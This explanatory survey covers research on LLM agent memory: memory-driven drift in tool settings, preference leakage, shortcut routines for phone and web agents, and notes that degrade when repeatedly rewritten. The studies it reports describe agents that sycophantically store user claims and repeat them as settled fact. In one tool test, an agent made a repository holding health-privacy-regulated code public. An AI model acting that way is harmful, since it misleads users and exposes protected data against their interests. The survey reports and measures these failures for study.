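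Users are less likely to notice a wrong setting in a tool call than an irrelevant remark in a reply. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied this problem with 105 invented work tasks. In one, an agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The tool's "validation_mode" setting should be "comprehensive" for a job like this, but the agent may choose "quick" because its memory includes the user's habit of skimming novels.

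Each task ran with no memories, with neutral ones, and with ones that reflected a trait such as impatience, thrift or a relaxed attitude to risk. The researchers then counted the important settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. If r_b is the share that worsened with the trait memories and r_n the share with neutral ones, the drift is

Δ = r_b − r_n.

Across eight models, r_b ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 and r_n from 0.05 to 0.12. The drift therefore comes from what the memories contain, not just from the extra text in the prompt.

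This too is a worst-case test, because the researchers refined the memories to cause as much drift as possible with GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped in memories of the same trait that came from another task and shared no words with the settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%.

An experiment on Llama 3.3 70B suggests why this happens. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity changed when they explicitly told it, for example, to favour speed over thoroughness. Memories of an impatient user shifted the activity in the same direction, as an instruction would. Across the five traits, pushing the activity back restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. Memory software can make this worse by storing a preference without its context, so that a remark about reading novels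 becomes a general preference for speed.

Many real tools have settings that could drift in this way. Dabas and colleagues had a model scan the descriptions of 6,062 publicly listed tools, and it flagged 10% of them as having such settings. They then tried to cause drift in copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, memories of the user's relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a new code project public instead of private, even though the project contained code subject to US health-privacy law.

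### Claims that an agent saves for later

Researchers wrote the memories in those tests, but *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write their own. In one example, a user who advises clients on decluttering insists that throwing things away is always wrong and promotes a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this in the user's profile. In a new chat, the user doesn't mention the method when asking for a beginner's guide for clients, but the agent writes one that tells clients to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

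The researchers ran the benchmark's 1,600 tasks with 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. After a five-turn chat, they deleted the conversation but kept any notes the agent had made. They asked three neutral questions in a new chat and measured how often the answers still relied on the user's claim. This "downstream failure" rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't.

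Some of that difference may arise because agents are more likely to save claims they already find persuasive. Comparing only runs of the same task reduces the difference from 32.5 to 28.4 points. The user's phrasing also mattered, as OpenClaw saved 77% of claims presented as a procedure for future tasks but only 7% of those presented as a personal opinion. In 38.8% of runs, the agent gave the recorded claim more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact.

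Newer models were less prone to the problem but still had it. In four model families, the latest generation had a failure rate of 16.8% without a saved claim and 40.8% with one, compared with 47.3% and 75.9% for earlier models. The failure rate was therefore 24 percentage points higher with a saved claim in the newer models and about 29 points higher in the older ones.

Several remedies reduced failures in tests on one model, MiniMax-M3. In Hermes-Agent, failures on related questions fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took back the claim in conversation, to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, and to 27.8% when the agent was told to treat all its notes as unverified. The results for OpenClaw were similar. A strong instruction not to save the claim in the first place reduced failures over all tasks to about the level of runs in which the agent had saved nothing.

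### Whether the two errors trade off

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that apply suitable preferences more often also misapply more of the unsuitable ones. Their figures support this only weakly. The correlation between the two rates is 0.49 across the ten models, but 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small model that applied few preferences of either kind. Six of the models applied 86% to 89% of suitable preferences, yet their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%.

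In PersistBench, models that missed fewer useful memories tended to leak more irrelevant ones, but the correlation was also weak (−0.38). The correlation with sycophancy was weaker still (−0.25). Claude Opus 4.5 missed far fewer useful memories than GPT-4o but had a similar leakage rate, so a model can be better at using relevant memories without being much worse at leaving out irrelevant ones.

Letting models reason before they answer had mixed effects. In BenchPreS, it increased both suitable and unsuitable uses of preferences in the two model families tested. In PersistBench, it raised leakage from 76% to 91% for Qwen3-235B, but the leakage rate was lower for the reasoning version of Kimi K2 than for the standard one, at 49.5% compared with 61.5%. Sycophancy was close to 100% for both families with or without reasoning.

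A direct instruction worked better for formal letters. Yoon and colleagues told four models to include preferences that suited the task and leave out the rest:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, before | After | Suitable preferences applied, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
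| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

With this instruction, Gemini 3 Pro went from the worst of the four to the best while losing less than four points. It could evidently tell which preferences were unsuitable, but didn't do so unprompted. The instruction also made reasoning an advantage, as the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B then misapplied fewer preferences than the standard version and applied more of the suitable ones.

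Instructions helped less in other tests. In the tool tests, telling GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones lowered the share of worsened settings from 0.50 to 0.33, which was still far above the 0.07 seen with neutral memories. In PersistBench, the best prompts improved GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but three other models remained highly sycophantic.

Filtering memories before the model sees them produces a much clearer trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question. The strictest setting cut leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the share of items with missed useful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories instead, leakage fell from 50% to 31% and the share with missed useful memories rose from 19% to 27%, while sycophancy barely changed.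 Relevance filters are poorly suited to preventing sycophancy because the memory that leads to it is often on topic. The engineer's opinion of stand-up meetings, for example, is relevant to a team's workflow, but the model mistakenly treats it as established fact.

Relevance can also be hard to recognise. A note that a user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer matters for meal planning because it suggests the user is vegetarian. Dabas and colleagues tested a filter on 50 cases that required this kind of inference. It kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

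## Turning repeated taps into a single action

An agent that knows what a user wants for lunch still has to order it one screen at a time. Every weekday it opens the same app and taps the same search box, calling the model before each tap to choose the next step. A shortcut that combines these taps into a single action removes the repeated work, but it can also preserve choices the agent made while ordering, such as which dish to order.

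### How AppAgentX builds a shortcut

*AppAgentX* (Jiang, Zhuang et al., 2025) describes a phone agent that creates shortcuts from its own history. A program called OmniParser finds and labels the buttons, text boxes and icons in a screenshot, and the language model chooses one of five basic actions: tap, long press, swipe, type text or go back. The agent carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and calls the model again.

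As it works, the agent records what happened in a graph, a set of nodes joined by links:

| Node | What it stores | What it links to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page | A description, a screenshot and a list of the elements on the page | The elements on it |
| Element | A description, a vector for its appearance and the action the agent took on it | The page that followed |
| Shortcut | A description of what it does and when to use it | The elements it uses, in order, with the action for each |

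The paper's main example is a search. Suppose a user asks the agent to look for noodles in a delivery app. The recording then contains three triples, each with a page, an action and the page that followed:

1. Home page, tap the search box, search page.
2. Search page, type "noodles", search page with the text filled in.
3. Search page with the text filled in, tap the search button, results.

The language model describes the pages and the element in each triple. The result of the tap helps the model infer what the element does. For example, a magnifying glass could mean "search" or "zoom", but a list of results after the tap shows that it means "search". Because the triples overlap, the model describes the search page more than once, so it merges those descriptions into one that also takes the whole task into account.

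The model then judges whether the task contains a routine that could become a shortcut. It relies on its general knowledge of apps, not on a count of past searches, so one recording can be enough. If it finds such a routine, it reads the descriptions and writes a "search" shortcut, stating when to use it and which three actions it replaces. The agent can now choose from six actions instead of five.

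A week later, the user asks for dumplings. The agent takes a screenshot, and an image-recognition network called ResNet-50 turns the picture of each element into a vector. The agent compares these vectors with the stored ones by cosine similarity and finds that the search box matches a stored element linked to the shortcut. The language model checks that the shortcut suits the request and fills in the new text, "dumplings". The agent then taps, types and taps again without calling the model between actions.

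Matching by appearance can find a button that has moved, as long as it looks much the same. The agent goes back to choosing single actions if nothing matches, the shortcut doesn't suit the request, it matched the wrong element, or the app responds unexpectedly. But an outdated choice of dish doesn't cause a visible problem, so it doesn't trigger this fallback.

### What the shortcuts added

Jiang and colleagues first tested the agent with GPT-4o on 50 tasks in nine apps, normally running each task five times. They compared it with GPT-4o alone and with AppAgent, an earlier phone agent that records what individual screen elements do.

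| Agent | Steps per task | Time per step | Tokens per task | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no memory | 10.8 | 26 s | 6,720 | 16.9% |
| AppAgent | 9.3 | 24 s | 8,460 | 69.7% |
| AppAgentX without shortcuts | 9.1 | 23 s | 9,260 | 70.8% |
| AppAgentX with shortcuts | 5.7 | 16 s | 4,940 | 71.4% |

The last two rows use the same memory, so the shortcuts account for the difference between them. The average task took 9.1 × 23 ≈ 209 seconds without shortcuts and 5.7 × 16 ≈ 91 seconds with them. Success rose by only 0.6 points, which is one or two runs out of 250. When a different program read the screen, shortcuts reduced the time from 202 to 93 seconds and raised success from 68.1% to 70.6%.

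One might expect fewer steps to mean fewer mistakes. If every step carried the same risk of failure, cutting the steps from 9.1 to 5.7 would have raised the success rate to about

0.708^(5.7/9.1) ≈ 0.81,

or 81%. The actual rate was ten points lower. The shortcuts probably replaced steps that the agent rarely got wrong, such as typing into a search box, and left it with the hard decisions. They may also have introduced some errors of their own.

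Most of the improvement in success came without shortcuts. AppAgent, which remembers only screen elements, completed about four times as many tasks as GPT-4o alone. Some of that gap may have causes other than memory, because the researchers called GPT-4o directly instead of running the same agent with its memory cleared.

Without shortcuts, AppAgentX's memory increased the number of tokens used per task because the model had more text to read. Adding shortcuts brought token use below the level without memory. The count covers only the task itself, though, so it seems to exclude the tokens used afterwards to describe pages and propose shortcuts.

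The times may also come from easier tasks, because Jiang and colleagues timed only tasks that every method completed, to keep failed runs from distorting the results. If those methods included GPT-4o without memory, the comparison covers at most about a sixth of the tasks. A separate analysis by task length suggests that AppAgentX saves more time on harder tasks. It saved an average of 12 seconds on tasks of up to five steps, 31 seconds on tasks of six to ten, and 75 seconds on longer ones.

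On three larger benchmarks, success improved much more:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success, AppAgent | Success, AppAgentX | Time, AppAgent | Time, AppAgentX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DroidTask | 158 | 46.3% | 88.2% | 106 s | 56 s |
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 41.7% | 62.5% | 147 s | 60 s |
| A3 | 201 | 10.3% | 39.3% | 135 s | 48 s |

These gains can't be credited to shortcuts alone, because AppAgent stores individual elements in its memory, while AppAgentX stores chains of pages and actions. Separating the two effects would require testing AppAgentX with its shortcuts switched off, which the researchers did only on the 50-task set. Shortcuts may well help more on these benchmarks than they did there, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

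GPT-4o scored 62.5% on AndroidWorld with this memory, but it is a 2024 model, so the score doesn't show how well current phone agents would do. The difference between the versions with and without shortcuts is more likely to hold for newer models than the scores are, though a stronger model might need fewer steps even without shortcuts.

### Preconditions, functions and programs

Other designs store more than a list of taps. *Mobile-Agent-E* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives each phone shortcut a precondition, which the model must check before using the shortcut, and arguments, which are values the agent supplies each time. The shortcut "Tap_Type_and_Enter", for example, takes the position of a text box and the text to type. Its precondition is that the screen shows an empty text box.

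Running on GPT-4o, the agent wrote six new shortcuts over 25 tasks, and several had faults:

- "Create_New_Note" taps a fixed point on the screen, so it would miss the button on a phone with a different layout.
- "Switch_App_And_Search" asks for the name of an app but never uses it, and omits the tap that would open the app.
- "Search_Location_in_Maps" contains an unnecessary tap.
- "Swipe_to_Reveal_Content" consists of a single swipe, so it saves no steps.

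Preconditions didn't always prevent mistakes either. In one run, the agent called a search shortcut while the phone was still showing the list of open apps, because the model had misread the screen.

Wang and colleagues scored each run by the share of human-written criteria it met, such as having read more than one review. With GPT-4o, learning from earlier tasks raised this score from 75.1% to 86.9% and cut the time per operation from 30.1 to 27.4 seconds. But the agent had also saved "tips", general advice in plain text. These probably account for much of the gain, because the score still rose from 79.7% to 87.5% in runs that used no new shortcuts. When the agent decided what to save, it could also see the remaining requests in the same group of tasks, which a real assistant couldn't.

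In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi et al., 2025), a web agent writes its routines as Python functions, which can call one another. The agent practises before users give it any tasks. It proposes a task the website might be useful for and attempts it, and a language model judges whether it succeeded. The agent turns a successful attempt into a function, tests it with invented arguments and fixes any errors. On a medicines website, it wrote a function that takes a pill's imprint, colour and shape and fills in the site's identification form.

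After 160 rounds of practice on each website, the functions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites. The weaker GPT-4o-mini improved from 9.2% to 14.1%. So shortcuts can raise success as well as speed when the agent often fails without them. Part of the gain may come from the tests' ten-step limit, because an agent that completes a long form in one call is less likely to run out of steps.

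The functions also introduced new kinds of errors. Sometimes the model failed to use the right function, and sometimes it supplied a bad argument. For example, when asked for chocolate chip cookies without nuts, it searched a recipe site for "chocolate chip, -nuts" and got no results.

*ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) saves a map of the whole application instead of a collection of routines. A crawler explores the site in advance and records the types of page it has, what an agent can do on each type and where each action leads. All forum pages count as one type, whatever posts they contain, so the map stays small.

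When a request arrives, the language model uses the map to write a complete program. Suppose the task is to count how many comments by a forum's most recent poster have more downvotes than upvotes. The program opens the forum, sorts it by date, opens the newest post, goes to its author's comments, reads the votes and counts the comments that qualify. If the model leaves out a step between two pages, ordinary software finds a route on the map. The software then replaces each operation with the stored clicks and runs the program. ActionEngine needed 1.5 to 3.5 model calls per task on average, compared with 7 to 16 for agents that choose one action at a time.

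Zhong and colleagues compared it with Claude Code, a step-by-step agent, on 655 WebArena tasks. Both used Claude Opus 4.6.

| Website | Success, Claude Code | Success, ActionEngine | Time, Claude Code | Time, ActionEngine | Cost of mapping | Tasks to recover the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 92.4% | 95.0% | 59 s | 18 s | $11.60 | 39 |
| Shopping | 79.7% | 87.0% | 97 s | 28 s | $16.90 | 44 |
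| Shop administration | 74.2% | 95.3% | 101 s | 31 s | $37.20 | 101 |
| GitLab | 89.0% | 89.0% | 79 s | 28 s | $29.50 | 88 |
| All | 82.7% | 91.2% | 87 s | 27 s | | |

The average cost per task fell from 40 cents to 5 cents. On GitLab, a site where programmers manage code, ActionEngine was nearly three times as fast but no more successful. Its largest gain in success was in shop administration, which involves long forms that span several pages.

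The gain in success depended on practice after the initial mapping. Before the test, the researchers ran one task of each type found in WebArena and let ActionEngine repair its map whenever something failed. These practice tasks had the same form as the test tasks but were not identical to them. With the original map, ActionEngine completed 73.1% of the test tasks, fewer than Claude Code, and only 55.0% on GitLab. The payback figures in the table cover only the initial mapping, so recovering the full cost, including practice, takes longer. *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey by Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), similarly notes that saving resources in one part of an agent can increase the resources used by the software that checks or organises its work.

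About 22 of ActionEngine's failures involved searches, because planning everything in advance meant choosing search terms before seeing any results. A step-by-step agent can try other words when a search returns nothing useful.

Claude Code's 82.7% completion rate without a map also shows how much models have improved since SkillWeaver's GPT-4o agent completed 22.6% of tasks without functions. The two tests differ in their sites and marking, but these differences are too small to explain the gap. As agents get better at navigating apps on their own, shortcuts prevent fewer failures, and more of their value comes from saving time and money.

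### When the interface changes

A saved routine depends on the app working as it did during the recording. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested the effect of app changes by running the same 180 tasks on GitLab version 15 and then on later versions, which had different layouts and page code. On version 18, each system ran once with an empty memory that it could fill as it went, and once with a frozen copy of its memory from version 15.

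| Memory system | New memory, version 18 | Old memory, version 18 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% | −14.4 points |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% | −11.1 points |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% | +0.6 points |

Agent Workflow Memory stores text descriptions of steps, and ReasoningBank stores written strategies. The model reads both as advice, so neither forces it to repeat old clicks. They still lost a lot, apparently because many entries mentioned details such as the identifier of a button or its position on the page. Writing a routine in words therefore doesn't protect it from changes to the interface. (Text workflows can also get worse as an agent adds to them, even if the software stays the same.)

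The old entries may not explain the whole loss, because the agent with a frozen memory also couldn't keep anything new, while the agent that started with an empty memory could learn from each task on version 18. The comparison also didn't include an agent without memory, so it doesn't show whether old memories were worse than none.

SKILL.nb avoids most of this loss by storing each step in up to three forms: code, a written procedure and a short statement of the step's goal. It also stores checks to run before and after the step. In a routine for requesting a code review, one check confirms that the agent has signed in, and another confirms that the right form has opened. If the code for a step fails, the agent follows the written procedure, and if that fails too, it works out how to do the step from its goal. The rest of the routine can still run as code.

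The system turns a step into code only after enough past runs support it, and returns the step to text if it keeps needing repairs. El Hattami and colleagues tested this mixture of code and text on 258 difficult WebArena tasks. The full system completed 38.4% of them, compared with 33.3% using only text, 31.0% using only code and 32.6% without the checks.

The benefit was larger when agents repeated tasks they had already completed. The researchers reworded the requests and changed the starting pages, then ran each task three more times without updating the memory. SKILL.nb's saved routines kept working in 91.7% of cases, compared with 76.2% for ReasoningBank and 71.6% for Agent Workflow Memory.

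PolySkill, another system in Bai and colleagues' survey, separates a routine's goal from the steps for carrying it out on a particular site, so an agent can keep the goal "search for a product" and replace only the clicks. Both designs rely on the agent noticing that a step has gone wrong, which is harder if a tool changes what it returns without raising an error.

### Leaving the choice of dish open

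If the user gives up pork, the app still works, and "reorder the usual" still buys the pork noodles even if the agent has corrected its note about the user's diet.

The agent could instead save a routine called "order lunch" that takes the dish as an argument. The steps for opening the app, finding the search box and paying stay fixed, but the agent has to supply a dish each time, which gives it a reason to check its current notes. Correcting a note can then change the next order without anyone rewriting the routine. Other choices that may change, such as the delivery address or spending limit, can also be arguments.

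SKILL.nb already makes this kind of change when it turns a recording into a reusable routine. In the code-review example, the original request named a particular project, two versions of the code and a reviewer, Roshan Jossy. The saved routine replaces them with inputs. AppAgentX also lets the model supply new text when it runs a shortcut.

Typed text is easy to replace in this way, but a tap can record a choice without naming it. If the agent first ordered lunch by tapping a picture of the pork noodles, the recording may contain no dish name to turn into an argument. An agent that matches by appearance would then return to the same picture. The app's "reorder" button has the same problem, since it repeats the whole previous order. To be able to order a different dish, the agent has to save a route that searches for the dish by name.

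Choosing the dish again would use up only a little of the time saved. AppAgentX's shortcuts saved about 118 seconds per task. If choosing a dish took as long as one ordinary step, 23 seconds, the routine would still save about 95 seconds.

The case for giving shortcuts arguments rests on how shortcuts work rather than on a measured benefit. Jiang and colleagues didn't test AppAgentX with user preferences, and none of the experiments on Mobile-Agent-E, SkillWeaver, ActionEngine and SKILL.nb changed a preference between saving a routine and using it. In one Mobile-Agent-E task, the user dislikes seafood but says so in the request. A direct test would save the lunch routine with and without an argument for diet, change the user's diet, and compare the orders with those of an agent that has no memory.

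Such a test would also need to count the mistakes the agent makes when filling in the routine's arguments. The agent may take the dish from a stale note, or fill in a setting from an irrelevant memory, as the models did in Dabas and colleagues' tool tests. An old choice can also remain in the routine as a default value or an example. SkillWeaver's functions include a log of earlier calls, so a lunch function might still list "spicy pork noodles" as an order that worked.

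A check before payment would catch some of these errors. SKILL.nb's checks can compare the page with the values in the request, so a lunch routine could confirm that the basket contains the dish the agent asked for. That would stop the order if the agent had tapped the wrong noodles, but not if it had asked for pork because its note was out of date, since the basket would then match the request.

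## What happens when an agent keeps rewriting its notes

A saved sequence of taps stays the same until something replaces it, but many agents rewrite their text notes every few tasks to condense a growing set of records into a few general lessons. Each rewrite can drop a detail or add a false rule. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by keeping the experience the same and varying how models turned it into notes. The notes usually helped at first and then became less useful. In some tests, the agent ended up doing worse than with no memory.

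### How agents turn tasks into lessons

Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), a method from 2024, gives a model the trajectories of completed tasks and has it write down the routines they share, called workflows. Each workflow has a short explanation and a series of steps, with placeholders for the details that vary. One workflow for a simulated online shop was to click the required colour, then the required size, then "Buy Now".

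ACE, from 2025, keeps a list of short lessons. One model call proposes lessons from each trajectory, a second decides which to add or change, and software merges any with very similar embeddings. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps its lessons and worked examples in a single document, which it rewrites after every task.

### One pass or a stream of updates

Zhang and colleagues had models write notes on the same trajectories in two ways. A model either read the whole collection and wrote its notes once, or read a few trajectories at a time and updated its notes after each batch, as an agent in daily use would have to. For comparison, one agent received the trajectories without any merging, and another had no memory. The agents normally read their entire memory before each task, so a failed memory search couldn't explain a poor result.

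In WebShop, the simulated online shop, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate was 0.64 with workflows drawn from 8 examples but only 0.20, the same as with no memory, when they were drawn from 128. The trajectories themselves remained useful as more were added.

In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell. In a longer run, GPT-5.4-mini went through 485 trajectories 20 times. Its average test score fell from 7.45 after the first pass to −7.68 after the tenth and −8.66 after the twentieth. By the tenth pass it had only ten notes, two of them exact copies of others.

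The researchers also compared the three consolidation methods with the trajectories they were meant to condense. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks in a text simulation, and AppWorld, which consists of tasks in simulated everyday apps.

| Test and model | No memory | Trajectories | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52% | 91% | 75% | 69% | 57% |
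| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 51% | 82% | 60% | 46% | 48% |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52% | 59% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% | 68% | 64% |

In ALFWorld, the trajectories beat every set of consolidated notes. The differences in AppWorld were smaller, and ACE did best there with Claude Haiku 4.5. A model had already shortened each trajectory separately, so the comparison is between summaries of single tasks and lessons merged from many tasks.

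### Forgetting how to solve a solved puzzle

In one test, Zhang and colleagues used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. In each, the model sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid into the second and writes a program to apply it. The researchers gave it correct solutions to the same 19 puzzles to consolidate into notes. With notes written in one pass, it still solved at least 18. When it instead updated its notes after each puzzle for ten rounds through the set, it solved only 10.

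According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of these puzzles, but the body of the paper gives 54% as its accuracy. The abstract seems to have reported the accuracy as the failure rate, which would be 46%.

The fall from 100% probably overstates the harm, because GPT-5.4 doesn't solve the same puzzles every time. When the researchers repeated the test ten times, the model averaged 55.8% with streamed notes and 70.0% with notes from one pass. They also tested it on a larger set of 33 puzzles that it could often solve without memory. It solved an average of 58.5% of these with no notes, 55.1% with notes from the first round and 38.5% with notes from the tenth. With the later notes, it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs. Choosing puzzles that the model could solve unaided favours the no-memory baseline, but it doesn't explain the drop of almost 17 points between the first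 and tenth rounds.

Input length doesn't explain the drop either. When the researchers padded the input with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### Agents in charge of their own notes

A more capable agent might avoid these mistakes if it could decide how to maintain its memory. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four models in OpenCode, a program for running coding agents. Each model could inspect, revise and delete its notes as it liked over 400 steps. The table shows each model's accuracy on 50 puzzles.

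| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps | Change from highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | −12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | −10 points |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | −22 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | −22 points |

Three models fell to their no-memory scores or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own. The paper's caption for these results is wrong that every model fell that far. GPT-5.5 had the least to gain from memory. At its best it solved only one more puzzle than it had without notes, and by the end it solved five fewer.

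The declines also look larger than they are because the researchers picked out each model's highest score afterwards. With 50 puzzles and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points, so the best of several scores will usually include some luck. That could account for much of a 10-point decline, but probably not one of 22 points. The same caution applies to the researchers' test of seven published memory systems, including Mem0, ACE and AWM, each of which fell from its highest score in at least one setting.

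### How rewriting spoils a note

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. First, the model groups experiences that don't belong together. Their puzzles came in six types, such as keeping the largest shape or keeping whatever lies inside a frame. When the model had to write lessons from every batch of eight examples, it often merged different types. One resulting note combined the frame rule with steps from two other types, although no puzzle called for that combination. When the model could keep examples unchanged, it took 568 examples before its store included all six types.

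The second cause is that a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies. Suppose a lunch assistant has three correct notes:

- For lunch alone, order the spicy pork noodles.
- When the vegetarian colleague joins, order tofu for both.
- When a meeting runs late, use the restaurant that delivers fastest.

The agent might first combine its notes into "Order pork or tofu depending on who is there, and choose fast delivery". In a second rewrite, it might shorten this to "Tofu suits everyone, so order it from the fastest restaurant". The user, who likes pork and often eats alone, now gets tofu every day, even though nobody's taste has changed and each original note was correct.

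One of the eight workflows for WebShop was to move to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no guidance on what counted as suitable or when to stop. With all eight workflows, GPT-5.4-mini bought the right item in 7 of 50 tasks and turned the page 421 times. After the researchers deleted this workflow, it bought the right item in 14 tasks and turned the page 181 times. GPT-5-mini improved from 18 successful tasks to 23. Each figure comes from a single run.

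In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 wrote ten good notes, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 notes began with advice to light every object with the desk lamp, which matters for only one of the six kinds of task. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original notes, 22 with the final notes, and 19 with no notes.

The third cause is overfitting, where a lesson describes the examples too closely to be useful elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model puzzles of one type, its notes kept working on exactly those puzzles but failed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, ACE produced a similarly narrow note that the agent should put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, although other tasks in the same group require a shelf or a countertop.

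To find out which part of an update causes the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do with its notes. It received the same puzzles in the same order, one at a time, and had to update its memory after each. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same types.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
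| Only add notes, while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solutions themselves | 76.6% |

Banning rewrites while still allowing deletion raised accuracy by 20.8 points. For the model that could only add notes, hiding the old notes helped about as much, raising its score from 50.0% to 70.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that an early mistake influences how the model interprets later examples. When the model updated its notes only once every eight puzzles, hiding the old notes no longer helped.

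The paper attributes the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information lost when the model first writes a lesson. But the solutions in the last row were program code. When the agent stored a description of each solution in words instead, its accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with lessons written once and never revised. Writing a lesson may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, with most of the loss coming from later rewrites.

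An automated search for a better prompt recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy with streamed notes from 47.9% to 66.3% on previously solved puzzles. The resulting prompt instructed the model to treat its notes as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

### Why agents still need to consolidate

Even the constantly rewritten notes in that experiment did not measurably lower GPT-5.4's accuracy on new puzzles below the 38.6% it averaged with no memory. Consolidation helped more when the model saw more evidence at once. With 32 puzzles per update, its accuracy after 400 puzzles was 59.0%.

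An agent can't keep everything, because raw records eventually outgrow the context window. Even adding notes without merging them became unworkable with eight puzzles per update. The model that couldn't see its old notes accumulated 4.8 times as many notes as the one that could, and eventually they no longer fit in its context window. Luo and colleagues cite research in which unrestricted memory growth lowered agents' performance because errors in old records spread to later tasks.

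Zhang and colleagues therefore tested an agent that could keep a raw solution, delete it or consolidate it into a lesson. The agent filled its store of raw solutions almost to the limit and wrote few lessons. Nearly all of its improvement came from the raw solutions, and adding the lessons raised its score by a few points. An agent with only the lessons did no better than one without memory.

The abstract also claims that agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. The paper's repeated runs don't support this. Across three batch sizes and three points in the stream, agents that could choose scored higher in only three of nine comparisons. At the end of the stream, they scored 49.0% against 43.2% with one puzzle per update, but 39.8% against 47.8% with eight. The evidence for keeping raw records is therefore stronger than the evidence that models consolidate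 them at the right times.

### Lessons travel better than records

Raw records did so well in these tests partly because they came from the same kinds of task as the test questions. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) examined what happens when an agent moves from one kind of task to another. The agent kept either full trajectories or about three general lessons from each. Before a new task, a keyword search selected one trajectory or one set of lessons.

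In ALFWorld, the first kind of task was to put an object somewhere, and the second was to put a clean object somewhere. In BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, the agent first carried out varied instructions and then had to find objects. The researchers measured how earlier experience affected the second task, B, with

forward transfer = accuracy on B after learning A and B − accuracy on B after learning only B.

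| Memory | ALFWorld: B only | ALFWorld: A, then B | Forward transfer | BabyAI: B only | BabyAI: A, then B | Forward transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectories | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 points | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 points |
| Lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 points | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 points |

Without memory, the agent completed 54% of the ALFWorld tasks and 49% of the BabyAI tasks. It did better with stored trajectories while it worked on one kind of task, but trajectories from another kind then interfered. For example, a record of putting a bowl on the fridge looks relevant to putting a clean bowl there, but it doesn't include washing the bowl. Most of the harm was in ALFWorld tasks that the agent couldn't do unaided, where its success rate dropped by 26 points. In BabyAI, the agent did worse with mixed trajectories than with no memory.

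The agent in this experiment wrote its lessons once for each trajectory and didn't rewrite them later, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agent kept rewriting its streamed notes. The two results are compatible because general lessons can help with unfamiliar tasks as long as the agent doesn't keep revising them.

An agent can fail to find old lessons even when they are left intact. When Hu and colleagues stored each BabyAI lesson as a separate entry, forward transfer rose to 15 points, but accuracy on the first task fell by 10 points after the agent learned the second. The second task had filled the store with nearly identical advice about searching a grid, which crowded the older lessons out of the search results. The forward transfer raised accuracy from 32% to 47%, which was still below the score with no memory. They ran each condition only twice.

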